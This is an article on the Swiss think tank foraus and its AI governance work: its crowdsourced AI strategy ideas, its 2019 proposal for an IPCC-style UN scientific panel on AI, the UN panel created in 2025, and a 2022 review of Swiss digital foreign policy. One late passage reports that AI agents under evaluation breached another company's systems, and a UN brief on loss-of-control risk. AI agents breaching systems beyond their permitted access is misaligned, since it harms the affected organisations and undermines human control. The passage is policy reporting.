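# foraus on digital foreign policy and AI governance

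## foraus, its Science & Tech programme and the first ideas for a Swiss AI strategy

foraus, short for Forum Aussenpolitik, is a Swiss think tank on foreign policy. Students from Zurich, Geneva and Bern founded it in 2009, and volunteers, most of them students, academics and young professionals, still write its publications. Between 2018 and 2023 some of them worked on artificial intelligence (AI) and on digital foreign policy, the part of Swiss foreign policy that deals with digital governance, cybersecurity and technology diplomacy. "Digital foreign policy" (*Digitalaussenpolitik* in German) is the name of the subject. The working group inside foraus that produced much of the writing had a different name, the Science & Tech programme. Its authors wanted Switzerland to play a larger part in AI governance, meaning the norms, laws and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI,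 and with what consequences.

### An association of volunteers

Anyone who joins foraus can pick a topic and write about it. foraus reports a voluntary board of 12, a staff of 11 in Bern and Geneva, and over 138 volunteers in active roles, among them policy fellows, blog editors and members of a review board. Nine regional groups in university towns organise events and look after members. According to the Open Think Tank Network's *The foraus Model*, foraus had around a thousand members almost ten years after its founding. (The network is an alliance of foraus and sister organisations in Germany, France, Britain and Austria.)

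foraus gets its money from foundations, private donors, membership fees and the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), Switzerland's foreign ministry. The ministry therefore helps fund an organisation that advises it. foraus says that it makes decisions independently of parties and donors and discloses its funding. The AI papers show no obvious deference to the ministry, but they mostly call for the federal government to do more, which ministries seldom object to.

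foraus as a body does not endorse what its authors propose. Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn (2019) state in a disclaimer at the end of their policy paper, *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, that their views "do not reflect the official position of foraus". "foraus calls for a UN panel on AI" is therefore shorthand for a call by these three members, whose text the think tank reviewed and published.

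foraus uses its format names loosely. Its classic product is the discussion paper, a researched argument with recommendations that is shorter than most academic work. In 2022, for example, Kevin Kohler and others wrote one on how realistic Switzerland's digital ambitions were. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* has "policy paper" on its cover but "*Diskussionspapier*" in its German summary. Policy briefs can come out of a workshop, and foraus' *Our Content* includes one from 2025 on food systems with 25 authors. Briefings appeared as a series in August 2023, including Begley and Guggenbühl's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Forschungsförderung* (2023) on AI and research funding. *Towards an Inclusive Future in AI* (Belinchon de la Banda, Bollmann and colleagues, 2019) collects other people's ideas under the label "policy recipes". The blog takes short commentary, such as foraus' unsigned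 posts *Switzerland to Confirm Robot as Cabinet Member* (2019) and *Inclusion in AI*.

| Date | Title | Authors | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | *Switzerland to Confirm Robot as Cabinet Member* | foraus, unsigned | Blog |
| 2019 | *Inclusion in AI* | foraus, unsigned | Blog |
| October 2019 | *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* | Kohler and colleagues | Policy paper |
| October 2019 | *Towards an Inclusive Future in AI* | Belinchon de la Banda and colleagues | Policy recipes |
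| 2022 | *Realitycheck der Ambitionen der Schweizer Digitalaussenpolitik* | Kevin Kohler and others | Discussion paper |
| August 2023 | *Künstliche Intelligenz und Forschungsförderung* | Begley and Guggenbühl | Briefing |

Another paper, from 2023, dealt with Switzerland's role in global AI governance. The foraus blog also covered related topics. The foraus home page from January 2021, archived by the University of Innsbruck, lists one piece on AI and disinformation and another on Swiss neutrality over "killer robots".

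A few Swiss institutions recur in these texts. The Federal Council (*Bundesrat* in German) is the government. Parliament elects its seven members, who each head one department. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) represents Switzerland in many digital and AI forums. The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI) handles science policy and, with the FDFA, runs swissnex, a network of outposts that connect Swiss research with innovation centres abroad. "International Geneva" is the usual name for the cluster of UN bodies, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and NGOs in that city. One of these UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), hosts the yearly AI for Good summit.

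### The Science & Tech programme

foraus uses thematic programmes to turn interest in a topic into publications. Volunteers lead the programmes, coach authors, review drafts and help promote the publications. Pascal Oberholzer, a materials scientist working as an engineer for an industrial corporation, joined foraus in 2018 as co-leader of the Science & Technology programme, with a focus on digitalisation. Kevin Kohler, who was a student in St. Gallen when the 2019 paper came out, was co-leader in 2022. Oliver Guggenbühl, a political scientist and data journalist by training, took over as co-leader at the start of 2023.

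In 2026 the programme's name survives as a title for individual fellows, who have probably replaced a working group with two heads. A list of people on the foraus website, stored in March 2026, gives Kohler, Guggenbühl, Nicolas Zahn, Alina Begley and several others the title "Policy Fellow: Science & Tech". In May, foraus' profile page *Alessia Maira* gave a newer member the same title. In August, foraus' *Kevin Kohler* called Kohler only a "Policy Fellow", in the domain of science and technology. The website groups blog posts on the subject under a theme with the German tag "tech-forschung" (technology and research).

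foraus is still interested in the subject. A recent post on its blog is about technology rules and the AI summit that Switzerland aims to hold in 2027. On its home page, *The Swiss participatory Think tank on foreign policy*, foraus announced two events for 26 November 2026, one on technology and international security and one on lethal autonomous weapons. But none of the papers on its publications page that month was about AI.

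### Crowdsourcing a strategy

The first AI project began with Policy Kitchen, a method and online platform that foraus launched in 2018 to collect policy ideas from anyone who wants to take part. Engagement Migros, a fund of the Swiss retail group Migros, paid for it. Organisers publish a question as a "challenge". At workshops, participants listen to an expert, map the issues, develop proposals in groups and upload them, while anyone else can add ideas online. Experts then comment on some of the ideas, authors work them up into "recipes", and foraus promotes the result through events and publications. Policy Kitchen's *Crowdsourcing policy recipes* (2019) reports that after one year the platform had run 10 challenges and held 30 workshops in 8 countries, with more than 600 participants, over 200 ideas but only 4 publications.

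foraus and swissnex San Francisco organised the challenge "Towards an AI Strategy for Switzerland". They asked how to prepare Switzerland for the opportunities and challenges of AI, and what a Swiss strategy should contain. At the time, more than 20 countries had already released or announced national AI strategies, but Switzerland had only a working group inside the federal administration. The Federal Council had set up the group in autumn 2018 under SERI's direction.

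The first workshop took place at Impact Hub Zurich on 27 November 2018. Daniel Egloff of SERI, the head of the federal working group, gave the keynote. According to Policy Kitchen's *AI Challenge Switzerland*, the participants included people from business, academia, the ITU and Microsoft, as well as students and curious individuals. Three days later, swissnex hosted the second workshop in San Francisco. Policy Kitchen lists guests from Google, the prize foundation XPRIZE, Fondation Botnar, the non-profit AI Commons and the telecoms company Swisscom. The third workshop was held with Microsoft at the Start Summit in St. Gallen. Policy Kitchen dates it to 22 March 2018, which must be an error for 2019, since the Zurich workshop was the first in the series. If so, the St. Gallen workshop came too late to contribute to the published list of 23 proposals, because the blog piece containing them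 is dated 20 February 2019 and mentions only two workshops.

One proposal, the "AI Bundesrat", stands by itself. foraus sorts the other 22 under five headings:

- Open data (four): incentives for private firms to open their data, trading on Switzerland's reputation for neutrality; a prominent project on the responsible use of health data; a platform where industry, researchers and government can collaborate; a global pool of open data for anyone developing AI for the public good.
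- Ethics and regulation (six): a map of existing ethical principles and ways to put them into practice; opt-in and opt-out rules for data collection; a Swiss association for self-regulation and standards; rules against inequality and new monopolies; a tax on AI automation and robots; a Swiss legal framework for AI, along with a neutral organisation on data collection.
- Global governance (four): Swiss support for the international panel on AI that France and Canada had proposed; a "Global AI Exchange" in Geneva; better alignment between technological growth and decision-making; new forms of global regulation, perhaps with a new international organisation.
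- Industry (four): help with AI adoption in the industries on which Swiss prosperity depends; a start-up cluster for managing personal information; a matchmaking service between AI start-ups and civil servants with problems to solve; a "Swiss AI" label for safe, sustainable and human-friendly systems.
- Education (four): interdisciplinary master's degrees; a week on AI and robotics in primary schools; lifelong learning; public outreach.

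The AI Bundesrat is the oddest of these ideas. The blog piece opens with a mock news report from Bern in 2026, where parliament has just elected a robot to the Federal Council. The robot writes its acceptance speech from polling data and old speeches to offend nobody, and promises to consult citizens' "deepest emotions" through a partnership with social media platforms. This works better as satire than as policy. The piece doesn't explain who would answer for the robot's decisions, or what purpose elections would still serve if the winner simply computes what voters already want. It is still useful in a brainstorming session, because it makes people say which parts of government they would never hand over.

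The Global AI Exchange was much more practical. The version on the Policy Kitchen platform proposed that Switzerland host a series of workshops, culminating at the AI for Good summit, so that countries with and without AI strategies could find areas for cooperation. Companies, academics and civil society would take part alongside governments. The workshops needed only a room and a partner, whereas a robot tax would need a parliamentary majority. The proposal named swissnex and Policy Kitchen as facilitators, so the organisers were well placed to carry it out, and within months they did so in modified form. Few of the other ideas had someone responsible for carrying them out.

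The 23 one-line ideas from two workshops show what an engaged, well-connected group found worth discussing in the winter of 2018, and may include some that a ministry would not think of. They cannot show what the Swiss public wants, because participants selected themselves and several worked for companies with a stake in the answer. The published list also gives no costs or ranking, and it does not reconcile conflicting ideas, such as self-regulation and a legal framework, or a tax on automation and support for AI adoption. A strategy consists largely of setting such priorities and resolving such conflicts. foraus concluded, more modestly, that the debate needed a much broader mix of people.

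The organisers sent all the ideas to the federal working group, which saw less of a gap than they did. According to SERI's *Artificial intelligence in the ERI sector*, the group concluded that the administration largely recognised the challenges of AI and that the responsible offices had already started many measures, across 37 priority areas. It also drew up guidelines for AI in the federal administration, which the Federal Council adopted in November 2020. The challenge had a more direct effect inside foraus, where it prompted a draft on institutional options for an international panel on AI that led to the policy paper by Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn.

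### What "inclusive AI" might mean

The workshop series that grew out of the Global AI Exchange had a narrower theme, inclusion. In spring 2019, foraus, swissnex and AI Commons ran 11 workshops in eight countries, where about 120 participants produced 43 ideas. The opening session took place at an ITU-hosted forum in Geneva. The programme in ITU's *Towards an Inclusive Future in AI* (2019) dates it to 12 April, but the later paper on the workshops gives 22 April. Eduardo Belinchon de la Banda and Jonas Nakonz of foraus wrote up the results with Benjamin Bollmann of swissnex San Francisco, Jessica Cussins Newman of UC Berkeley and Anna Jobin of ETH Zurich. Their paper appeared in October 2019 together with the one on a UN panel, and foraus presented both at Geneva's Graduate Institute on 24 October. Policy Kitchen's *Towards AI strategy challenge completed publication out now* puts the audience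 at 80, while foraus's project page puts it at 110.

Governments, companies and other bodies had published at least 90 sets of principles for ethical AI, and nearly all endorsed inclusiveness or something close to it. But Belinchon de la Banda and colleagues point out that IBM used the term to mean unbiased algorithms, Microsoft accessible design, and the OECD economic growth that reaches everyone. If the meaning changes from text to text, the consensus is superficial and nobody can check whether a signatory has kept its promise.

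The paper draws six meanings from the 43 ideas: systems without bias against particular groups, open access to data and algorithms, user rights and transparency, inclusive growth, equal access to education, and inclusive governance. Each came with proposals. For bias, participants wanted checks at every stage of a system's life, because cleaning the training data alone would miss errors that enter later. Under one proposal, successful AI companies would pay 2 to 3% of their profits into a fund for projects that serve the UN's development goals. Almost a quarter of the ideas concerned education. Participants disagreed on governance. Many wanted one binding ethical framework for the whole world, while others thought full consensus unlikely and preferred competing standards, provided that users could see and choose among them.

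The paper is better on the problem than on the remedy. The authors argue that a vague definition is meaningless, while a precise one risks leaving out any group it doesn't list and makes coordination harder. They do not resolve this dilemma, and only ask anyone who uses the term to say which meaning they intend, which is sensible but a modest result after 11 workshops. Some outside reviewers added the useful correction that many systems contain a bias on purpose, so identifying bias and showing it to users should come before trying to remove it.

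The editors also strongly influenced how the proposals were sorted. In the interim blog post, foraus had grouped participants' proposals into three clusters; by October there were six. None of the ten cities named as workshop venues is in Africa, although the paper discusses the gap between North and South at length. The authors acknowledge that crowdsourced policy lets anyone speak but neither guarantees equal representation nor gives participants any power to decide.

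### Rules for its own use of AI

In April 2026 foraus, which relies on texts written by volunteers, issued guidelines on AI use for its staff and volunteers. They draw on federal and EU principles and on foraus's own papers about AI governance. Authors may use tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for drafts, summaries, research and proofreading. The lead author remains responsible, and a human must check and approve the final version.

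Authors who draft with AI must always say so in a footnote, and they must also note when they use it for research. They don't have to disclose AI translations, but a human must correct them. Authors must check AI output against primary sources and may not use AI as their only source. They must label scenarios about the future as hypotheses. Before using a tool, they should test it for accuracy and bias, for instance by varying their prompts.

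The rules for images are stricter. They allow AI images only as illustrations, where there is a real need, and never in official reports. Each image must have a watermark or caption that names the tool. Realistic images are banned because they could mislead. In 2019, foraus illustrated its interim post on inclusive AI with photorealistic faces of people who do not exist, and said so in a caption. The new rules would ban those images even with the caption.

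foraus plans a yearly workshop on AI tools and ethics and a yearly review of the guidelines. Authors who hide their use of AI risk extra rounds of revision or a refusal to publish. The guidelines do not explain how reviewers would detect it, so in practice the system rests on authors' honesty and on the originality declaration that they accept when they first submit an idea.

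## The 2019 proposal for a UN scientific panel on AI

The draft prompted by the Policy Kitchen challenge became a policy paper in which Kohler and colleagues mainly called for a permanent scientific body inside the UN to tell governments what AI can do, where it is heading and which policies work. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments, and wanted Switzerland to help bring the new body to Geneva. In 2025 the UN created a scientific panel on AI with a similar purpose but quite different ways of choosing members and agreeing on findings.

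### Four gaps and a forecast

Many AI initiatives were under way in 2019. Within the UN system alone, the ITU hosted its summit, UNESCO was studying ethics, the International Labour Organization was studying jobs, and government experts were discussing autonomous weapons. Kohler and colleagues complained that nobody had an overview and identified four gaps.

The first gap was in putting principles into practice. Most of the published ethical principles were aspirations without red lines, so it was unclear whether they changed anyone's behaviour. The proposal cites a study of 168 students and software developers in which a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on decisions. The second gap was in monitoring and forecasting. No institution continuously tracked even the amount and distribution of the world's computing capacity. The steady improvement of weather forecasts shows that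 people can get better at predicting very complex processes.

The third gap was global participation. The debate had started in the West, but China was quickly becoming a leader in AI research, and the technology would affect every other country too. The last gap was a shared long-term vision. Countries had adopted the internet without deciding what they wanted from it, and the authors thought countries should make that decision earlier for highly advanced AI.

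A scientific panel can do more about some of these gaps than others. It can pool data, compare policies and bring together scientists from many countries, but it can't settle what kind of future people should want. Apparently for this reason, the proposal leaves the long-term vision to a separate public dialogue.

To show what was at stake, the 2019 proposal cites a 2017 survey in which AI experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 40 to 45 years, around the early 2060s. The survey records what researchers believed before the current generation of AI systems and is too dated to use as an estimate today. In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. It also cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four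 to seven months. Faster progress makes a monitoring body more urgent, but it also makes the IPCC a less suitable model because each of its assessments takes years.

### How the IPCC works, and where AI differs from climate change

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC as an independent body that does no research of its own. Governments nominate scientists, and three working groups pick each chapter's lead authors and review editors from among them. One group assesses the physical science of climate change, another its impacts and how societies can adapt, and the third the ways to limit it. NGOs may only observe. A full cycle takes five to seven years, and special reports cover questions that come up in between. The first assessment report was the basis for the UN climate convention, which later led to the Paris Agreement.

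In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence.

Kohler and colleagues see real similarities between AI and climate change. Both are complex and uncertain, cross borders and affect future generations. Both also give countries an incentive to race to the bottom on regulation, and both carry a small chance of extreme harm. But AI has direct military uses, so arms races and deliberate misuse matter much more. AI could also do enormous good, and people disagree about which long-term AI future they prefer, whereas almost everyone would prefer little or no warming.

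This last difference probably weakens the analogy most, because climate scientists can report on a quantity that everyone wants to keep low, and AI has no equivalent. The proposal also notes that AI and climate change affect each other, and it repeats a forecast that computer hardware could use 20 to 50% of the world's energy by 2030, which now looks far too high.

### Suggestions A to F

Suggestion A would open the panel to every country and put it inside the UN. France and Canada had launched their own plan for an international AI panel in the G7, a group of rich democracies, and then moved it towards the OECD. Kohler and colleagues grant that a small group can agree faster, but they expect the countries left out to evade or undermine its rules. Their example is the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Brazil, India and China refused to join partly because they had not helped design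 it. Poorer countries would need help to take part. Travel grants and training made up about half of the IPCC's early budget, and Kohler and colleagues want developed countries to fund similar support.

Under suggestion B, governments would nominate the scientists. Companies and civil society could observe and submit material but would have no vote on the final reports. The paper presents this as a compromise between the United States and its technology companies, which favoured a largely non-governmental approach to the internet, and China and Russia, which wanted governments in charge. The public dialogue on long-term futures would be more open, with civil society fully included.

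Limiting companies to observer status protects the panel from lobbying, but it also lets them choose what they submit, which is a bigger problem for AI than for climate science. SERI's *Internationale Gremien und künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), a federal report published two months before the paper, notes that knowledge about AI is often concentrated in large technology companies. According to the same report, Switzerland's position is to include business, civil society and technical experts in political decisions, so the paper's proposal was less inclusive on this point than the government's position.

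Under suggestion C, the panel would have three working groups, like the IPCC. One would monitor and forecast what AI can do, another would study its effects on society, and the third would review which policies and other mechanisms work. Under suggestion D, member states would report regularly on technical and legal developments at home. The panel would do no original research, because the authors feared that such a large membership would make it slow and political. They preferred a separate, leaner UN research organisation that could also run a helpdesk for governments without their own experts.

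Suggestion E departs furthest from the IPCC. Each country would have one vote, and a qualified majority would decide. Kohler and colleagues blame the IPCC's consensus approach for a narrow picture of the climate problem that paid too little attention to weak signals of catastrophe. They also argue that it let a few unimportant countries block whatever didn't suit them. They would rather have the report describe scientific disputes than leave them out.

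The proposal sets no voting threshold for adopting findings. If the threshold were two thirds and all 193 UN members voted, a finding would need 129 votes to pass, and 65 votes against would block it. Under consensus, a single state could block it. A simple majority would require only 97 votes, but the proposal's authors feared that this would weaken the reports' authority and deter large powers from joining.

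A two-thirds rule has its own problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. The developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN has 134 members, so if they voted together they could narrowly pass a finding that every other state opposed, including the United States and the EU countries. A report adopted that way would have little authority in the places where companies build much of the most advanced AI.

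Under Suggestion F, which deals with speed, assessment cycles would take less than five years, special reports would cover unexpected advances, and a working group would look for warning signs of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change society as profoundly as the industrial revolution did.

### Too much government or too little

Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, once negotiated on AI at the UN for the developing countries' bloc. Oweke wrote about the UN's own panel in June 2026 and raised a problem that applies to any "IPCC for AI". Heavy government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility. It also takes time, and approving IPCC reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The problem could well be worse with AI, since the states approving the text would also be competing over the technology.

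The best reply is the other half of Oweke's argument, that governments trust bodies that respond to their priorities and can easily ignore a panel that works in complete isolation from them. The useful question is therefore which tasks governments should have. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to separate the roles of governments and experts while the UN negotiations were under way. Their *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommends an advisory council of 40 states, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups.

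This reply is a good defence of letting governments choose the questions, but a weaker defence of letting them approve the answers. Kohler and colleagues' voting rule makes deadlock less likely, but a vote by 129 governments on a scientific finding is still political.

### Reception

At the Geneva launch in October 2019, according to Policy Kitchen, Nicolas Zahn discussed the paper with Amandeep Gill, former executive director of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The other guest speaker was Sacha Alanoca of The Future Society, an AI policy think tank. The authors thank Alanoca for comments on the text.

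The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace reprinted the English summary in an online notice and said that the main conclusions echo some of its own earlier work, by Regina Surber and Barbara Weekes. The notice is favorable but doesn't evaluate the design of the proposed panel.

Gill is now an under-secretary-general and coordinates the secretariat of the UN's AI panel, but his appearance at the launch is not evidence that the paper influenced the UN. France and Canada had already modelled their plan on the IPCC in 2018, before foraus made the comparison. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) instead traces the UN panel to an advisory body that the Secretary-General created in 2023, whose recommendation went into the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on the details.

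### The panel that the UN created

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), dates from 26 August 2025. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and, alongside it, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and civil society discuss cooperation. People often compare the panel to the IPCC, as the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes. Set beside the foraus design, it looks like this:

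| | foraus proposal, 2019 | UN panel, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries, represented by scientists | 40 experts in a personal capacity, for three years |
| Selection | Nomination by governments | Open call, list from the Secretary-General, appointment by the General Assembly |
| Companies | Observers without a vote | Company employees can be members |
| Mandate | Speed, causes and large-scale effects of AI progress | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
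| Working groups | Three main groups | As needed |
| National reporting | Regular | None |
| Original research | None | None |
| Agreement on findings | Qualified majority of countries | Broad consensus among the experts |
| Main reports | Cycles under five years | Every year |
| Urgent matters | Special reports, a group on warning signs | Thematic briefs |

The largest difference is how much power governments have. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. Governments could nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General drew up the list, with at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The UN does not review or approve the findings. The panel's report says it reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. This avoids both the single-state veto that worried Kohler and colleagues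 and the bloc voting that their rule would allow.

The General Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Switzerland joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, although no member is listed under Switzerland.

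Whether those 117 votes would have met a two-thirds rule depends on how votes are counted. They would have fallen 12 short if the rule applied to all 193 members, but 80 would have been enough if only votes for and against counted. Anyone who wants to revive suggestion E would first have to settle which count applies.

Panel members who are independent of governments can still have ties to industry. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Suggestion B had stronger safeguards against this. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) find in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has yet to show how it understands and secures its independence. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but leaves the panel to write most of its own procedures.

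The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and governance, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

Parts of the report address gaps that foraus described in 2019. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also finds that dozens of governance instruments are in use but their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured, so the first of those gaps is still open.

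The thematic briefs come closest to suggestion F. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the first appeared on 21 September, after an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat the uncertainty as reassurance.

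Kohler and colleagues would probably have welcomed a brief within months of such an event, but they wanted a standing group that looks for warning signs before something goes wrong. The second brief addresses another of their concerns, the position of poorer countries, and covers the skills, data and institutions that countries need to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed it on 20 November. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both the panel and the Dialogue at its review of the Global Digital Compact, also planned for 2027.

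### What became of the six recommendations to Switzerland

The paper's first recommendation was a federal AI strategy with a foreign policy component. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Future* (2025), by the association digitalswitzerland, still listed the lack of a strategy as a Swiss problem. The association was coordinating a public-private action plan with OFCOM and the consultancy Accenture. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti had encouraged the plan, which was meant to contribute to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Such a plan can set priorities, but it doesn't bind the Federal Council as the Council's own strategy would.

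The second was a task force to bring AI institutions to Geneva, perhaps under the FDFA, with OFCOM, SERI, the canton and the city. There is no clear sign that the Federal Council created one. The federal report of August 2019 had already set out a lighter arrangement. OFCOM's existing discussion platform, the Plateforme Tripartite, would coordinate Swiss positions on AI, while the FDFA, OFCOM and the Geneva authorities would look into expanding the ITU's AI for Good summit.

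The third recommendation, a tech ambassador who would deal with big technology firms and promote Swiss values, fared better. The FDFA later put an ambassador, Benedikt Wechsler, in charge of a digitalisation division. His role was broader than the one the paper proposed, but it gave companies and other governments a senior contact.

Kohler and colleagues recommended that Switzerland help shape the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the new name of the Franco-Canadian panel, and offer Geneva as the seat of its secretariat. Six of the seven G7 digital ministers had backed the original plan in May 2019, but France and Canada could not launch the panel at that summer's G7 summit, possibly because of American opposition. The French government's early draft, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, gave industry and civil society seats on the steering committee beside states and scientists,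 a larger role than Kohler and colleagues would have given them.

GPAI started in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States but not Switzerland. The OECD hosted its secretariat in Paris, and its centres of expertise were in Montréal and Paris. Canada had announced the Montréal centre in September 2019, a month before the foraus paper came out, so Geneva was already late to compete with Montréal. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI, and Switzerland joined through its OECD membership. By then GPAI had become a forum for like-minded countries and their experts, without the universal membership proposed in suggestion A.

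The last recommendation was to encourage the UN to set up an AI research centre and helpdesk in Geneva. The 2025 resolution provides for neither, but it has the Global Dialogue alternate each year between Geneva and New York. The first session took place alongside the AI for Good summit. The panel's secretariat includes ITU staff, but the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in New York coordinates it. foraus's 2022 review looked at why it is hard for Geneva to attract new institutions.

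## The 2022 review of Switzerland's digital foreign policy

*Realitycheck der Ambitionen der Schweizer Digitalaussenpolitik* (Kohler, Pangrazzi and Zahn, 2022) compared the federal government's aims in digital foreign policy with the staff, coordination and political support behind them. It appeared almost three years after the UN panel proposal, which two of the three had co-written. All three liked the aims, above all the plan to make Geneva what foreign minister Ignazio Cassis had called the "international capital of digital governance", but doubted that the means were sufficient.

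The three authors knew the field well. Sara Pangrazzi was writing a doctorate in law at the University of Zurich. Nicolas Zahn worked for the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation that the finance minister had helped to launch and that the paper lists among the efforts to strengthen Geneva. Former staff of the FDFA's special envoy for cyber policy commented on the draft. These connections may help explain the paper's polite tone. It refers to "a certain need for clarification" on structures, resources and coordination. But foraus' *Digitalaussenpolitik* (2022), the press release of 11 July, quotes Pangrazzi calling this need "weighty" and states that coordination, capacity and political will are lacking.

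### A pile of strategies

The main document under review, the Federal Council's *Strategie Digitalaussenpolitik 2021–2024* (2020), responded to a request from parliament. In 2017 Claude Béglé, a member of the lower house, asked how Switzerland could become the world's "epicentre" of governance in cyberspace and suggested a Geneva convention on digitalisation, with a neutral organisation to implement it. The house passed the request by 113 votes to 78. The strategy rejected the convention because Western states feared that a new treaty would weaken the principle that existing international law applies online. It set four fields of action: digital governance, prosperity and sustainable development, cybersecurity, and digital self-determination, meaning people's control over their data. The Federal Council also wanted to house "institutional pillars" of a future system of digital governance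 in Geneva.

Other departments had plans of their own:

| Department in charge | Strategy | Main aims abroad |
|---|---|---|
| FDFA | Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–2024 | International rules, Geneva as a hub, cybersecurity, trustworthy data spaces |
| Finance | National cyber strategy 2018–2022 | Norms for states in cyberspace, help for other countries in building cybersecurity |
| OFCOM's department, later the Federal Chancellery | Digital Switzerland | A say in digital governance, standards that reflect Swiss interests |
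| Defence | Cyber strategy 2021–2024 | Joint exercises and cooperation with foreign partners |
| Economic affairs | Foreign economic policy strategy | Common rules for digital trade |

Kohler and colleagues found no serious contradictions between these documents, partly because their shared goals, such as protecting Swiss interests online, are general enough for everyone to agree on. But the documents lacked detail. Digital Switzerland had many goals but few budgets or measurable indicators. On mobile networks, it stressed environmental impact but left out the security questions around 5G equipment. The FDFA's strategy hardly discussed staff or money and did not mention the ministry's Digitalisation Division, which the FDFA announced only a few months later.

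The 2022 review compared the situation to Switzerland's e-government projects, where a 2018 evaluation had found a similar gap between the ambitions and the abilities of the organisations in charge.

### Generalists and committees of three

Switzerland recruits its diplomats as generalists, and they pick up specialist knowledge on the job. The long reading list for the *Concours Diplomatique*, the entrance competition for the diplomatic service, contained nothing on technology. As far as the authors knew, diplomats who moved to a digital post had no internal database of expertise to draw on and had to teach themselves. The authors proposed recruiting some specialists and training everyone else.

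They also thought that a country's record at home affects its influence abroad. Estonia gains from its reputation for digital government, while Switzerland then ranked much lower for open government data and digital government. The argument is somewhat harder to make now that Switzerland has come first in the business school IMD's 2025 digital competitiveness ranking, according to the Federal Council's *Strategie Digitale Schweiz 2026*. But that ranking measures something broader than how well the state itself uses technology.

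Coordination was the harder problem, because digital questions involve more than one department. If a large company proposes a new internet protocol in a technical forum, OFCOM's department is responsible for the forum, but the FDFA is responsible for the geopolitics. Similarly, the defence department is responsible for military cooperation on cyber defence until it affects Swiss neutrality.

The Federal Council can form committees of up to three of its seven members. Its cyber committee consisted of the heads of finance, justice and defence. Its digitalisation committee consisted of the heads of finance, economic affairs and the interior, along with the Federal Chancellery. Neither included the FDFA or OFCOM's department, so neither could coordinate digital foreign policy. Kohler and colleagues suggested a new committee made up of the FDFA, OFCOM's department and a third department. Their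 alternative was a wider body like the one for China policy, in which division heads from all seven departments meet with the support of a secretariat. The wider body looks like the better choice because, by their count, four departments had major digital strategies with a foreign policy component, and a committee of three would always leave one out.

Three months before the foraus paper appeared, the ministry had chosen a lighter arrangement for AI. The FDFA's *Artificial intelligence and international rules* (2022), a report to the Federal Council, found that global AI rules were emerging on five levels: international law, non-binding "soft law", national laws with effects abroad, technical standards and companies' own rules, and faits accomplis created by technology firms. Its example of the last is Apple's plan to scan users' photos for child abuse material, which the company postponed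 after protests. The report proposed four measures: a pool of legal experts, coordination of Swiss positions through the existing Plateforme Tripartite, a conference with a standards organisation in Geneva, and a mandate to negotiate a Council of Europe instrument on AI. The Federal Council's *Switzerland to contribute to global rules on artificial intelligence* (2022) announced closer contact with experts and standards bodies and more coherent positions abroad. The Plateforme Tripartite is quicker to use than a new committee because it already exists, but as an administrative body it can't settle a dispute between two federal councillors.

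The foraus review also found no clear Swiss positions on the EU, the United States, China and Russia. Open questions included whether Switzerland should join European efforts to depend less on foreign cloud providers and chips, and what it should do about Huawei. The company was building the 5G network of the Swiss operator Sunrise and ran a research site in Zurich while Washington was recruiting allies against such suppliers. The review accepted that a government would not publish its answers before negotiating, but asked that departments at least discuss them regularly among themselves. It also saw a reason for Swiss restraint in public, for instance over naming the states behind cyberattacks, because a host that speaks up loudly for Western values may seem less impartial.

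### Three ways to strengthen Geneva

The paper's central argument starts from three ways Geneva could gain influence: organisations already there could take on more tasks, organisations elsewhere could move there, or states could found new ones there.

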